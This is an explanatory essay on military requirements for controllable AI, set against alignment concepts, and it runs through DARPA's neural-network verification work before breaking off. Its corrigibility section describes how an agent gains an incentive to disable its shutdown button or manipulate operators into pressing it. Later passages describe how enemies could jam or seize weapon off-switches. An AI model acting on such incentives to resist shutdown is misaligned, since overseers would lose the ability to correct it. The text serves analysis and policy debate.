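# Controllable AI as a Military Requirement, and Whether It Makes Alignment Research a Weapons Asset

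## What military control of AI and AI alignment each mean

In military usage, controllable AI is artificial intelligence that follows orders, behaves predictably and stops on command. AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue only the goals its developers or users intend. Armed forces want controllability because they want to use AI in war, while alignment developed as a civilian research field among people worried about machines more capable than their makers. Because the two overlap, some argue that an advance in alignment is also an advance in weapons, which a country at war should keep from its enemies.

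### A drone without a radio link

Suppose an operator sends an armed drone after a truck carrying a rocket launcher. The truck is alone on a road outside a town. Enemy jamming cuts the drone's radio link, and the truck then drives into a crowded market. The drone is a minute away, and nobody can contact it.

The drone's commander sent it to destroy the truck, and would not want it to give up whenever its link drops briefly, since the enemy could then defeat every such drone with a cheap jammer. But the commander gave the order assuming the road would be empty. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) has a rule that roughly fits this case. Its policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to complete its attack within limits of time, place and circumstance that match what its commander and operator intended.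 If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. With the link down it cannot get input, so it must break off. The directive's glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and classes unacceptable harm to bystanders as an "unintended engagement". It also states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never attacking, a qualification the commander would welcome.

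The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had a rule for lost links. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon aboard an unmanned craft, if it lost communications, not choose and attack targets that no authorised operator had selected. The matching paragraph of the 2023 edition omits that sentence. The rule would not have settled this case, because an operator did select the truck and only the surroundings changed.

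An alignment researcher would also want the drone to break off, but would have different concerns. One is whether the drone has learned the commander's goal or only something that coincided with it in training. If engineers rewarded a learned controller for hits on a test range with no bystanders, it may have learned only to reach the truck. Another is whether a much more capable system would try to repair a lost link or use the loss to avoid being recalled. The researcher would also ask whether the drone should obey if the link comes back and the commander orders the strike despite the crowd. Alignment researchers disagree on this last question, partly because they use "alignment" to mean at least three things.

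### Three things that alignment can mean

One common definition of alignment is making AI behave in line with human intentions and values. *The Alignment Community Is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) takes this definition from Ji and colleagues. Intentions and values can differ, and *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between alignment with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The three meanings of alignment that matter most for military purposes are instruction-following, corrigibility and value alignment.

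Instruction-following means doing what the person in charge asks, as that person meant it. The person or body whose instructions an AI system exists to serve is usually called its principal. A narrow definition of alignment, often called intent alignment, comes close to this: an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers motive but not skill, so an aligned assistant can still misread an order or miss a side effect. Whether the operator's wishes are good is a separate question. The definition is also loose, since nobody has a precise account of what "trying" means in a machine. In the drone case, the operator's intended meaning matters because a drone that took its order literally would follow the truck into the market.

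Motive and result can come apart among people too. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, the platoon's snipers and its machine-gun team all indicated an approaching enemy. Ramos authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers suffered wounds. Everyone involved was trying to do what Ramos wanted, so by the narrow definition they were perfectly aligned. (Ramos's own lesson is that in close combat among civilians machines should inform the decision to kill and people should make it.)

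Corrigibility is accepting correction, retraining or shutdown without resistance. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, started from the observation that resistance is the default for an agent that picks whatever action best serves its goal. Almost any goal goes better if the agent keeps running and keeps that goal, so the agent has a reason to stop people from changing it, even if it knows that they meant to give it a different one. A corrigible system, on their account, does at least four things:

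- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves its programmers' ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Soares and colleagues used a small model to show why it is hard to build an agent that accepts being shut down. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent is scored on its ordinary task. If somebody does, it gets a fixed reward *r* for shutting down. For illustration, suppose the task yields 10 points and the chance of a press is one half. An agent that leaves the button alone then expects 5 + 0.5*r* points. If it can disable the button for a 1-point penalty, it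 is certain to score 9, so disabling the button is the better choice whenever *r* is below 8. If *r* is above 10, the agent does best by making sure that somebody presses the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Setting *r* at exactly 10, the most the task could yield, removes both incentives in this simple case. But none of the schemes that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements, which included building successors that also obey shutdown commands.

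Later work brought corrigibility closer to obedience. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The second condition separates corrigibility from plain instruction-following, because a system that misleads its overseer and then does exactly what the overseer says would not be corrigible.

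Value alignment means that an AI system acts on good values, which may require it to decline an order. Gabriel, summarizing the 2020 paper, divides the problem into a technical part (how to encode values in a machine so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to encode). However, *What is it to solve the alignment problem* defines success without assuming that AI systems share human values. In today's language models, the most visible sign of trained-in values is refusal, which is when a model declines a request because of its training.

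If the drone's link is restored and it receives an order to strike the crowded market, it will fire if it only follows instructions, but may decline if it is value-aligned. Corrigibility determines whether the drone accepts an abort and whether it lets its operators retrain it afterwards. It does not by itself determine whether the drone fires, so a drone could decline the strike and still be corrigible.

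### The White House's four properties

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies now have official definitions of what they want from AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires them to ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to update the weapons directive accordingly.

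| Property | Meaning in NSPM-11 | Nearest alignment term |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | No exact match; closest to competence at following instructions |
| Robustness | Keeping up performance in varied conditions, including ones outside the intended use | Goals that carry over from training to new situations |
| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives | Instruction-following |
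| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it | Corrigibility |

Reliability is the weakest match for alignment. It covers batteries and sensors as much as goals, and Ramos's platoon shows that a team can share its leader's aim and still fail. A system can also be reliable and misaligned. If the written requirement is "destroy the truck", the drone that flies into the market has performed as required. Alignment researchers spend much of their effort on the gap between what someone wrote down and what they wanted, which the definition of reliability does not cover.

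Both fields worry about robustness when conditions change, but they measure different things. The White House definition concerns the level of performance. Alignment researchers fear a system that keeps all its skill in new conditions but applies it to the wrong goal. For example, a drone over the market could aim perfectly at the wrong targets and still pass an accuracy test.

Steerability comes closest to alignment as most laboratories practise it. Its definition covers a system's internal behaviour as well as its outputs. It falls short of value alignment because it refers to a "given" set of objectives and does not specify who gives them or whether they are any good. Steerability is also an ability people have over a system, which an enemy who captured the system might have too, whereas an aligned system is aligned with somebody in particular.

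Controllability resembles corrigibility, and for present-day weapons the difference may hardly matter. Both involve people who can see what a system is doing and correct it. But strong enough restraints would make a system controllable even if it would resist given the chance. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build such a system, since a machine smarter than its makers might find a way around limits that seemed solid to them. They wanted a system with no incentive to resist. The two also differ when the drone loses its link. No person can then monitor or correct it, and the commander has to rely on whatever its engineers built in beforehand. Corrigibility can survive a lost link because it is a disposition of the system itself.

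The two terms also differ on who corrects the system. Soares and colleagues wrote about correction by a system's programmers. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify an AI system the forces depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. A model that accepts correction from the company that trained it may therefore be a liability for a military buyer. The principal has to be the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as the designated succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective".

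The word "lawful" is about as close as the memorandum comes to value alignment. AI systems must operate in accordance with law and policy, while commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties. None of the four properties is an ability to refuse an order. The Pentagon's older principle from 2020, "governable", does not include that ability either. It requires that AI be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people be able to disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour, so it does not cover a strike that a commander intended.

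A commander also needs reason to believe that a weapon has these properties. Assurance is evidence from testing, proof or monitoring that a system will behave as required. Assured autonomy is engineering that supplies this evidence for machines that act on their own and contain learned parts. One of its techniques, run-time assurance, pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted monitor that takes over when the controller nears an unsafe state. Such a monitor aboard the drone could turn it away from the market without a radio link, provided its sensors could recognise a crowd.

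### The argument in numbered premises

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Armed forces need control over AI before they can use it widely.
2. Alignment research produces that control.
3. Whatever raises the usable power of a weapon is a weapons asset.
4. Therefore a state at war will treat advances in alignment as weapons engineering.

Some people would add a further step: the state should withhold those advances from its enemies.

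NSPM-11 gives premise 1 some official backing. The White House wants frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) broadly available to national security staff without delay, and it makes the four properties a condition of adopting any AI. A permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation, illustrates premise 3. The lock does not make the explosion more powerful, but it can make the weapon more useful to a government, which can station the weapon in places where it would not otherwise trust the people nearby. Likewise, a military will rarely use a drone that might follow a truck into a market, however good the drone's aim.

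The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which in turn depends on "control" meaning the same thing there as in premise 1. The comparison above suggests that the meanings nearly match for steerability, partly match for controllability, and overlap little for reliability. Value alignment could even reduce a commander's control. Ball and Hackemann offer some support for the premise. They call alignment methods dual-use, a term that usually means useful for both civilian and military purposes, and ask what happens when a malicious actor sets the goals. Their evidence concerns censorship and manipulation through models such as Grok and DeepSeek, not weapons. It makes it plausible that the methods work for whoever has them, but doesn't show that they would make a drone more dependable.

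The conclusion also needs a premise about how governments will act, because a government could overlook a weapons asset or treat alignment as a matter of ethics and compliance. The case for withholding alignment research further assumes that an enemy with better-controlled weapons is a worse enemy to have. Civilians in a market near a target might disagree, because better-controlled weapons may be less likely to hit them.

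The claim that militaries put speed before control is an objection to premise 1, and the claim that obedience is not alignment is an objection to premise 2. Doubts about whether a rival state would see alignment as weapons engineering count against the inference to 4. The claim that a rival's controllable weapons are a protection counts against the case for withholding.

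## The Pentagon's case that control is a combat capability

The argument's first premise is that armed forces need control over AI before they can use it widely. Commanders remain responsible for attacks they delegate to a subordinate or a machine, so they have good reason to delegate only what they can predict. They may therefore leave an unpredictable weapon unused. If they do use it, it may kill friendly troops or widen a conflict that the government meant to keep small.

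Faster combat increases the need for control. *AI Principles*, drafted in 2019 by the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, on a future in which AI acts in "seconds and microseconds". Nobody can approve each shot at that pace, so a commander who doesn't trust the machine has to do without it. The board considered practical AI "often brittle", and thought that analysing unanticipated behaviour was key to deciding whether to field a new technology. Its example of good practice was the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had run for over 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release that harmed people or marine life. The board offered this record as an engineering standard, but it also has military value, since fewer ports would probably admit a navy known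 for reactor accidents.

Some evidence suggests that armed forces hold back autonomy they already have. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb, could chase a chosen target without a data link, but human pilots mostly flew them until the final dive. Israel's Harpy drone, by contrast, has found and attacked enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s. A radar gives off a distinctive signal, which may be why an army was willing to let a machine hunt for it. Law, politics and the company's reputation could also explain the restraint with the Altius, so these examples are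 weak evidence at most.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

The harm done by poor control is easier to document. The Patriot is a US air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies incoming objects. It can fire automatically or on an operator's command. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 pilot, apparently under threat from a Patriot radar, fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

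The Defense Science Board, another panel of Pentagon advisers, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. If there were two million such chances and the system erred once in a million, the expected number of mistaken engagements would be two. An error rate that looks negligible on a test range can lead to deaths at that scale, and the armed forces now want far more drones than they ever had Patriots.

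The Defense Science Board also found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The second shootdown shows why operators needed more control. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 weapons directive, recounts it in *Army of None* (2018). A false missile track appeared on the crew's screens, and they were ordered to make their launchers ready. The order did not give them permission to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

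The case does not fit the officials' argument perfectly. A human crew authorised the shot at the Tornado, so putting a person in the loop did not ensure control. The US also kept using the Patriot, which suggests that armies will tolerate some risk to their own side from a weapon that stops ballistic missiles. Finally, engineers wrote the Patriot's classification rules by hand, whereas a learned controller may have no written rule to inspect after an accident. This makes the officials' worry more serious for AI than for the Patriot.

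There is less evidence on escalation, and no well-documented case of an autonomous weapon starting or widening a war. The fear is that two automated forces could react to each other faster than their governments can talk, and the Defense Innovation Board recommended research on this risk.

### What the weapons directive demands

The Pentagon's weapons directive turns these worries into rules. The Department of Defense wrote the 2012 edition to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and kept that aim almost word for word in 2023. This goes beyond an ordinary reliability requirement because an engagement counts as unintended if it hits people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Failure therefore depends partly on what people intended, not only on what was in the specification.

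The Department of Defense set out the testing rules in a short section of the 2023 edition. The main ones are:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts, and must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior".
- If the weapon contains AI, they must check that the AI is robust and that its algorithms can take rapid reprogramming on new data.
- After the first round of operational testing, they must examine every later change for damage to critical safety features.
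- Each new operating state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again.

Before a new autonomous weapon goes into service, senior officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that turns up later. This requirement resembles corrigibility in alignment research, but the directive covers only people's ability to make the change. It assumes that the weapon will not resist, which is reasonable for present-day weapons.

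The Patriot figures show why very rare errors are hard to rule out by testing. If a weapon errs with probability *p* in each encounter, the chance of *N* encounters without an error is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *p*, testers need roughly 3/*p* error-free trials, enough to bring that chance down to 5%. For an error rate of one in a million, that is about three million trials, each resembling the battlefield. The directive requires only "sufficient confidence" and leaves the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research chief. Confidence about very rare errors has to come from other evidence, such as mathematical proof or monitoring during use.

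A new autonomous weapon usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Several classes of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. The Patriot, the system behind the best-known accidents, would seem to qualify when it intercepts missiles, so it could skip the senior review but not the tests. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

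None of this requires a person to approve every attack. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* suggested otherwise, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get one approved. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it never defines. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

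### From the 2019 draft to the 2020 principles

The Pentagon's general AI principles cover far more than weapons. The Defense Innovation Board proposed five principles in 2019, after a 15-month study that drew on more than 100 experts. The secretary of defense adopted five with the same names on 21 February 2020, but the wording had changed, most noticeably in the "governable" principle.

| Point | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | Adopted text, 2020 |
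|---|---|---|
| What the system must detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How it stops | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | An ability to "disengage or deactivate", with no mention of who or what does so |
| What triggers the stop | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |
| Qualities to test under "reliable" | Safety, security and robustness | Safety, security and effectiveness |
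| What people remain responsible for | Development, deployment, use and outcomes | Development, deployment and use |

The draft's phrase "human or automated" allowed automatic shutdown without requiring it. The adopted text still permits automatic shutdown but no longer explicitly offers it as an option. This change matters little for weapons, because the directive's rule on breaking off an attack already covers them, and a weapon that breaks off by itself has disengaged automatically. The directive has no equivalent rule for AI systems that are not weapons, such as planning software.

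The omission of "escalatory" may matter more. The 2020 principle covers unintended escalation in theory, since it is a kind of unintended behaviour, but escalation is easy to miss in practice because it depends on how the other side reacts. A drone that returns fire across a border may escalate a conflict while working exactly as its designers specified. Testers who see the word "escalatory" are more likely to include such a scenario. Neither text explains the change, which could have been made simply to shorten the wording.

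America's allies have settled on similar language. NATO's principles of October 2021 include "governability", which closely follows the American text of 2020 and gives disengagement and deactivation as examples of responses to unintended behaviour. The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers stopping a system under its principles of responsibility and reliability rather than in a separate principle. The responsibility principle requires clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. Neither set of principles mentions automatic shutdown or escalation by name.

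### The 2026 memorandum and the missing revision

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, made assurance one of four pillars of policy, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. The assurance pillar includes the four required properties and a call for rigorous testing. The memorandum requires only that AI be "designed" to have these properties, whereas the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the pillar as assuring that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable. A system can be designed to have a property and still lack it, so much depends on how good the tests are.

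Section 5(d) comes closer than any other passage to treating control research as a military asset. It orders agencies to prioritise research and development on technologies that enable the four properties "in fulfillment of mission requirements", which include constitutional protections. They must also develop capabilities and practices that maintain the national security agencies' leadership in the field. The word "alignment" does not appear, and the section has no deadline or dedicated funding. The leadership requirement is explicitly subject to congressional appropriations.

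Two neighbouring orders do have deadlines, both about 3 October 2026. One requires a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance. The other requires standard methods of testing and verifying national security AI, which officials are to write "at appropriate classification levels" and publish "where appropriate". Some of the government's knowledge of how to establish that an AI system is dependable may therefore become secret. The strategy's stated purpose is to protect critical AI systems. The memorandum does not list keeping enemies from building dependable weapons of their own as an aim of either document.

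The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the weapons directive, and called for a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December. On 2 December, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a new headquarters meant to bring the military's drone programmes together by October 2027. The article does not mention a new directive, but this is weak evidence because it is about something else. The Pentagon may have finished a revision and kept it internal, although it cleared the 2023 edition for public release.

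The contents of the revision are therefore unknown. The memorandum states one purpose, the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The phrase is striking to an alignment researcher because it treats obedience to a particular principal as a quality of the machine as well as of the people around it. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that possible changes did not worry him much because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more concerned and wrote to the defence secretary to ask for details of the update.

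Just Security points out a gap in the directive that a good revision could close. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular tank formation. Suppose a brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The drones might search the area for tanks from that formation, or they might attack any tank they find. The directive does not specify which of these actions the operator's original choice covers. A commander who doesn't know this can't predict what the weapon will do, even if it performs well in tests.

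### Stopping a weapon by law

Several proposals before Congress would make the ability to stop a weapon a legal requirement. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the most detailed one, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, on 4 June 2026. It would require mechanisms that let commanders or operators intervene in the use of force or terminate it during a mission, and a fail-safe that enables manual control when an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the system. Each requirement applies only "when appropriate given system design", and the whole list applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

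The qualifications are broad, but the fail-safe could hardly work without them. If a drone has nobody aboard and an enemy has jammed its link, an operator cannot take manual control. The duty makes sense for a crewed ship or vehicle, but the Pentagon could reasonably argue that the drone's design makes the duty inappropriate.

Kelly's bill is stricter about evidence. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without human supervision before it entered service. The certificate would depend partly on an independent team that tries to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of incidents, modelled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report near misses. It would include cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent but never fired.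 Such near misses are valuable for the statistical reason given earlier: serious errors are too rare to learn from alone. (One clause protects weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, so the Patriot would again get lenient treatment.)

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which it completed on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft mostly follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes large parts of Kelly's. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include methods for intervention or termination, and have fail-safes for manual control. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee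 is not trying to slow autonomy down and seems to share the officials' view that control and wider use go together. However, the testing office that would do much of the checking faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

The House committee's version, as Liang describes it, gives the Pentagon more discretion, telling it to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee went further in wanting the directive to cover mission planning as well as weapons, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". A strike early in the war in Iran shows why that might matter. US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that, NOTUS reports, was labelled as a military facility in their data, which was reportedly out of date. An off-switch on the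 weapon would not have helped, because nobody watching the strike had reason to use it.

Representative Barrett of Michigan offered a floor amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), that would prohibit autonomous weapons from using AI for offensive lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment". The amendment would write the directive's undefined phrase into law but still would not require a built-in way to stop the weapon.

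None of the 2027 proposals appears to have become law. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before in protest at the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress did enact nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for 2026. The ones the Institute for Law & AI considers most notable create a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way of assessing the models the Pentagon uses. Neither of these assurance measures sets a rule for stopping a weapon in action.

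### What an enemy can do to an off-switch

All these texts treat the ability to stop a weapon as plainly desirable, although an enemy can attack that ability in a war.

An order to stop usually travels by radio, which an enemy can jam. Armies already build weapons that keep operating without a signal. In Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight and finish the attack after losing the signal, according to Just Security. Russia's V2U, a flying bomb deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. An off-switch for such a weapon may fail just when nobody is supervising it.

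The reply is to build stopping conditions into the weapon before launch, such as a time limit, a boundary it will not cross, or a kind of target it will not attack. Control then depends less on the switch and more on how consistently the weapon keeps to its limits, which strengthens the officials' case for reliability. Designers still have to decide what the weapon does when it loses its link to the operator. If it turns back, an enemy can stop it with inexpensive jamming, but if it continues, the operator can no longer veto the attack. A sensible commander might choose one setting for a warship on the open sea and another for a truck near a town. Both sides in Ukraine have also flown drones connected by optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect, though the cable limits their range.

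The enemy might also gain control of the switch by stealing codes, breaking into the network or recovering a crashed drone. The Pentagon's directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm an intruder could do. Encryption also helps, as do separate codes for each weapon, which prevent one stolen code from stopping the whole fleet. Even with these measures, requiring stronger proof before a weapon obeys a stop order makes it less likely to obey the enemy but more likely to ignore a real order, perhaps because the signal is weak or damaged.

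If an intruder gains access to a weapon's off-switch, the harm is fairly limited because the weapon only stops. The ability to reprogram a weapon quickly, which the same directive requires, is more dangerous because an intruder could use it to change what the weapon attacks. The more thoroughly its owners can correct a weapon, the more harm an intruder could do with the same access, so security has to improve along with control.

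Predictability raises a different problem, because an enemy might also learn to predict the weapon. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written by Arthur Holland Michel for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs as consistently as it did in testing. Operational predictability is whether people can anticipate its individual actions in a particular mission. A system can be technically predictable but operationally unpredictable, because its actions also depend on surroundings that nobody foresaw.

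Commanders can often accept some unpredictability in a drone. They need to know that it will stay inside a certain area, attack only certain targets and stop at a certain time. They rarely need to know which way it will turn next, which is what the enemy most wants to know. A drone that picks its route at random within firm limits is therefore predictable enough for its commander and still hard to ambush, although there is a larger range of behaviour to test.

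This reply works less well against an enemy who studies the weapon. Thousands of drones may run the same software, so a pattern of paint or heat that fools one is likely to fool them all, whereas human pilots make different mistakes. The directive requires AI in weapons to withstand such deception, but software that behaves consistently also has consistent flaws. The enemy can also exploit limits that protect civilians. If drones reliably break off near crowds, the driver of the rocket launcher has a reason to park in the market. Human soldiers who obey the laws of war face the same trick, and their armies accept this disadvantage in order to fight lawfully.

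## How assured autonomy works and what it has delivered

In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, announced the Assured Autonomy programme. It aimed to supply evidence that testing alone cannot give about machines with machine-learned components.

Standard certification methods suit machines whose behaviour engineers can fully specify. Collins Aerospace, an aviation company that led one of the programme's research teams, explains that civil certification expects engineers to specify and verify a component's correct behaviour completely before it operates, and that military procurement refers to the civil rules. DARPA's programme description, *Assured Autonomy*, adds that current methods assume a system stops learning once it is in service. A neural network that finds a runway's centre line in camera images is hard to certify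 this way even if nobody retrains it, because nobody can fully specify what a centre line looks like.

Engineers routinely check aircraft software by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and measuring how much of the code runs during testing. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins engineer Cofer (2023) argued that neither check works on a neural network. No individual weight corresponds to a requirement. And because the network performs much the same arithmetic on every input, a few tests can run all of the code without showing how the network will handle an unusual image.

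Aviation's safety standard is also too strict to demonstrate by testing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from the Air Force's research laboratory, gives the commercial threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*p* rule given earlier, showing this by testing would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight.

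DARPA's alternative was "continual assurance", in which engineers would give provisional evidence of safety at the design stage, then monitor and update it as the machine and its surroundings changed. The programme's research teams mainly used formal verification of the network, detection of unfamiliar inputs, run-time assurance, and a safety argument that changes during operation.

### Proving what a neural network will do

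Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within some limit for a whole range of inputs, such as every aircraft position within two kilometres, whereas a test checks only one input. This is possible because many networks consist of units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. The network's possible inputs therefore fall into regions, and within each region the network reduces to one linear formula that a solver can check. This is difficult because there can be so many regions. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, although most never occur.

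Researchers have tested verification methods mostly on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a huge table, which a later proposal compressed about a thousandfold into 45 small networks. One formal requirement is that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that its algorithm took a hundredth of a second to find a violation in each of two networks, but 20 and 32 seconds to prove that two others complied. The proofs took longer because they had to cover every case, whereas one bad case is enough to show a violation.

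Even a network that meets this requirement may steer an aircraft into a collision, because the requirement covers only one piece of advice at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked the whole loop, in which the aircraft turns as advised and then receives new advice. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of cases, and then worked backwards from every possible near-collision to see whether a normal encounter could lead to it. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies in a straight line.

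The search found unsafe encounters within about a minute, and they also occurred in the original system without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger. Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, roughly 680 to 820 miles per hour. They proved the rounded version safe at those speeds by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Few drones fly that fast, and the proof failed at slightly lower speeds.

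Bak and Tran also compared their backward search with random testing. They simulated 150 million random encounters in which the two aircraft were converging in altitude, and only about seven ended in a near-collision. The aircraft under test was flying at 343 feet per second or less in all of them, but the backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second. Anyone relying on random testing would therefore have had false confidence about safety at higher speeds.

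Proofs of safety exist for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified two open-source systems modelled on early versions of the real ones. But Bak and Tran note that one earlier proof for a simplified system assumed that both aircraft flew at fixed speeds.

The method has also been useful on a network that flew. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, describe a collision avoider that Boeing developed with DARPA funding. They trained a small network by trial and error on about a million simulated encounters, equal to three years of flying. In more than 10,000 further simulations, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time, and in 2021 the team demonstrated it on a full-size Cessna. Most of the failures began with the aircraft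 already too close. A later analysis that Cofer presented, using a verification program called Marabou, found a more serious fault in which the network in some cases did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance. Osipychev and colleagues had concluded that the system needed an additional safety layer.

These networks take only a few numbers as input, such as distance, speed and angle, whereas a weapon that looks for trucks has to process images made up of thousands or millions of numbers. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, a project within the DARPA programme, aimed to verify networks as large as VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, in under an hour or so. But in 2023 Cofer still thought that only simple networks that take a few well-defined sensor readings, and no images, could meet the most demanding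 certification standards. Engineers can prove that slightly changing a picture's brightness will not change the network's answer, but they face a more basic problem in proving that the answer is right, because they have no formula for "a picture of a truck".

### Noticing an unfamiliar input

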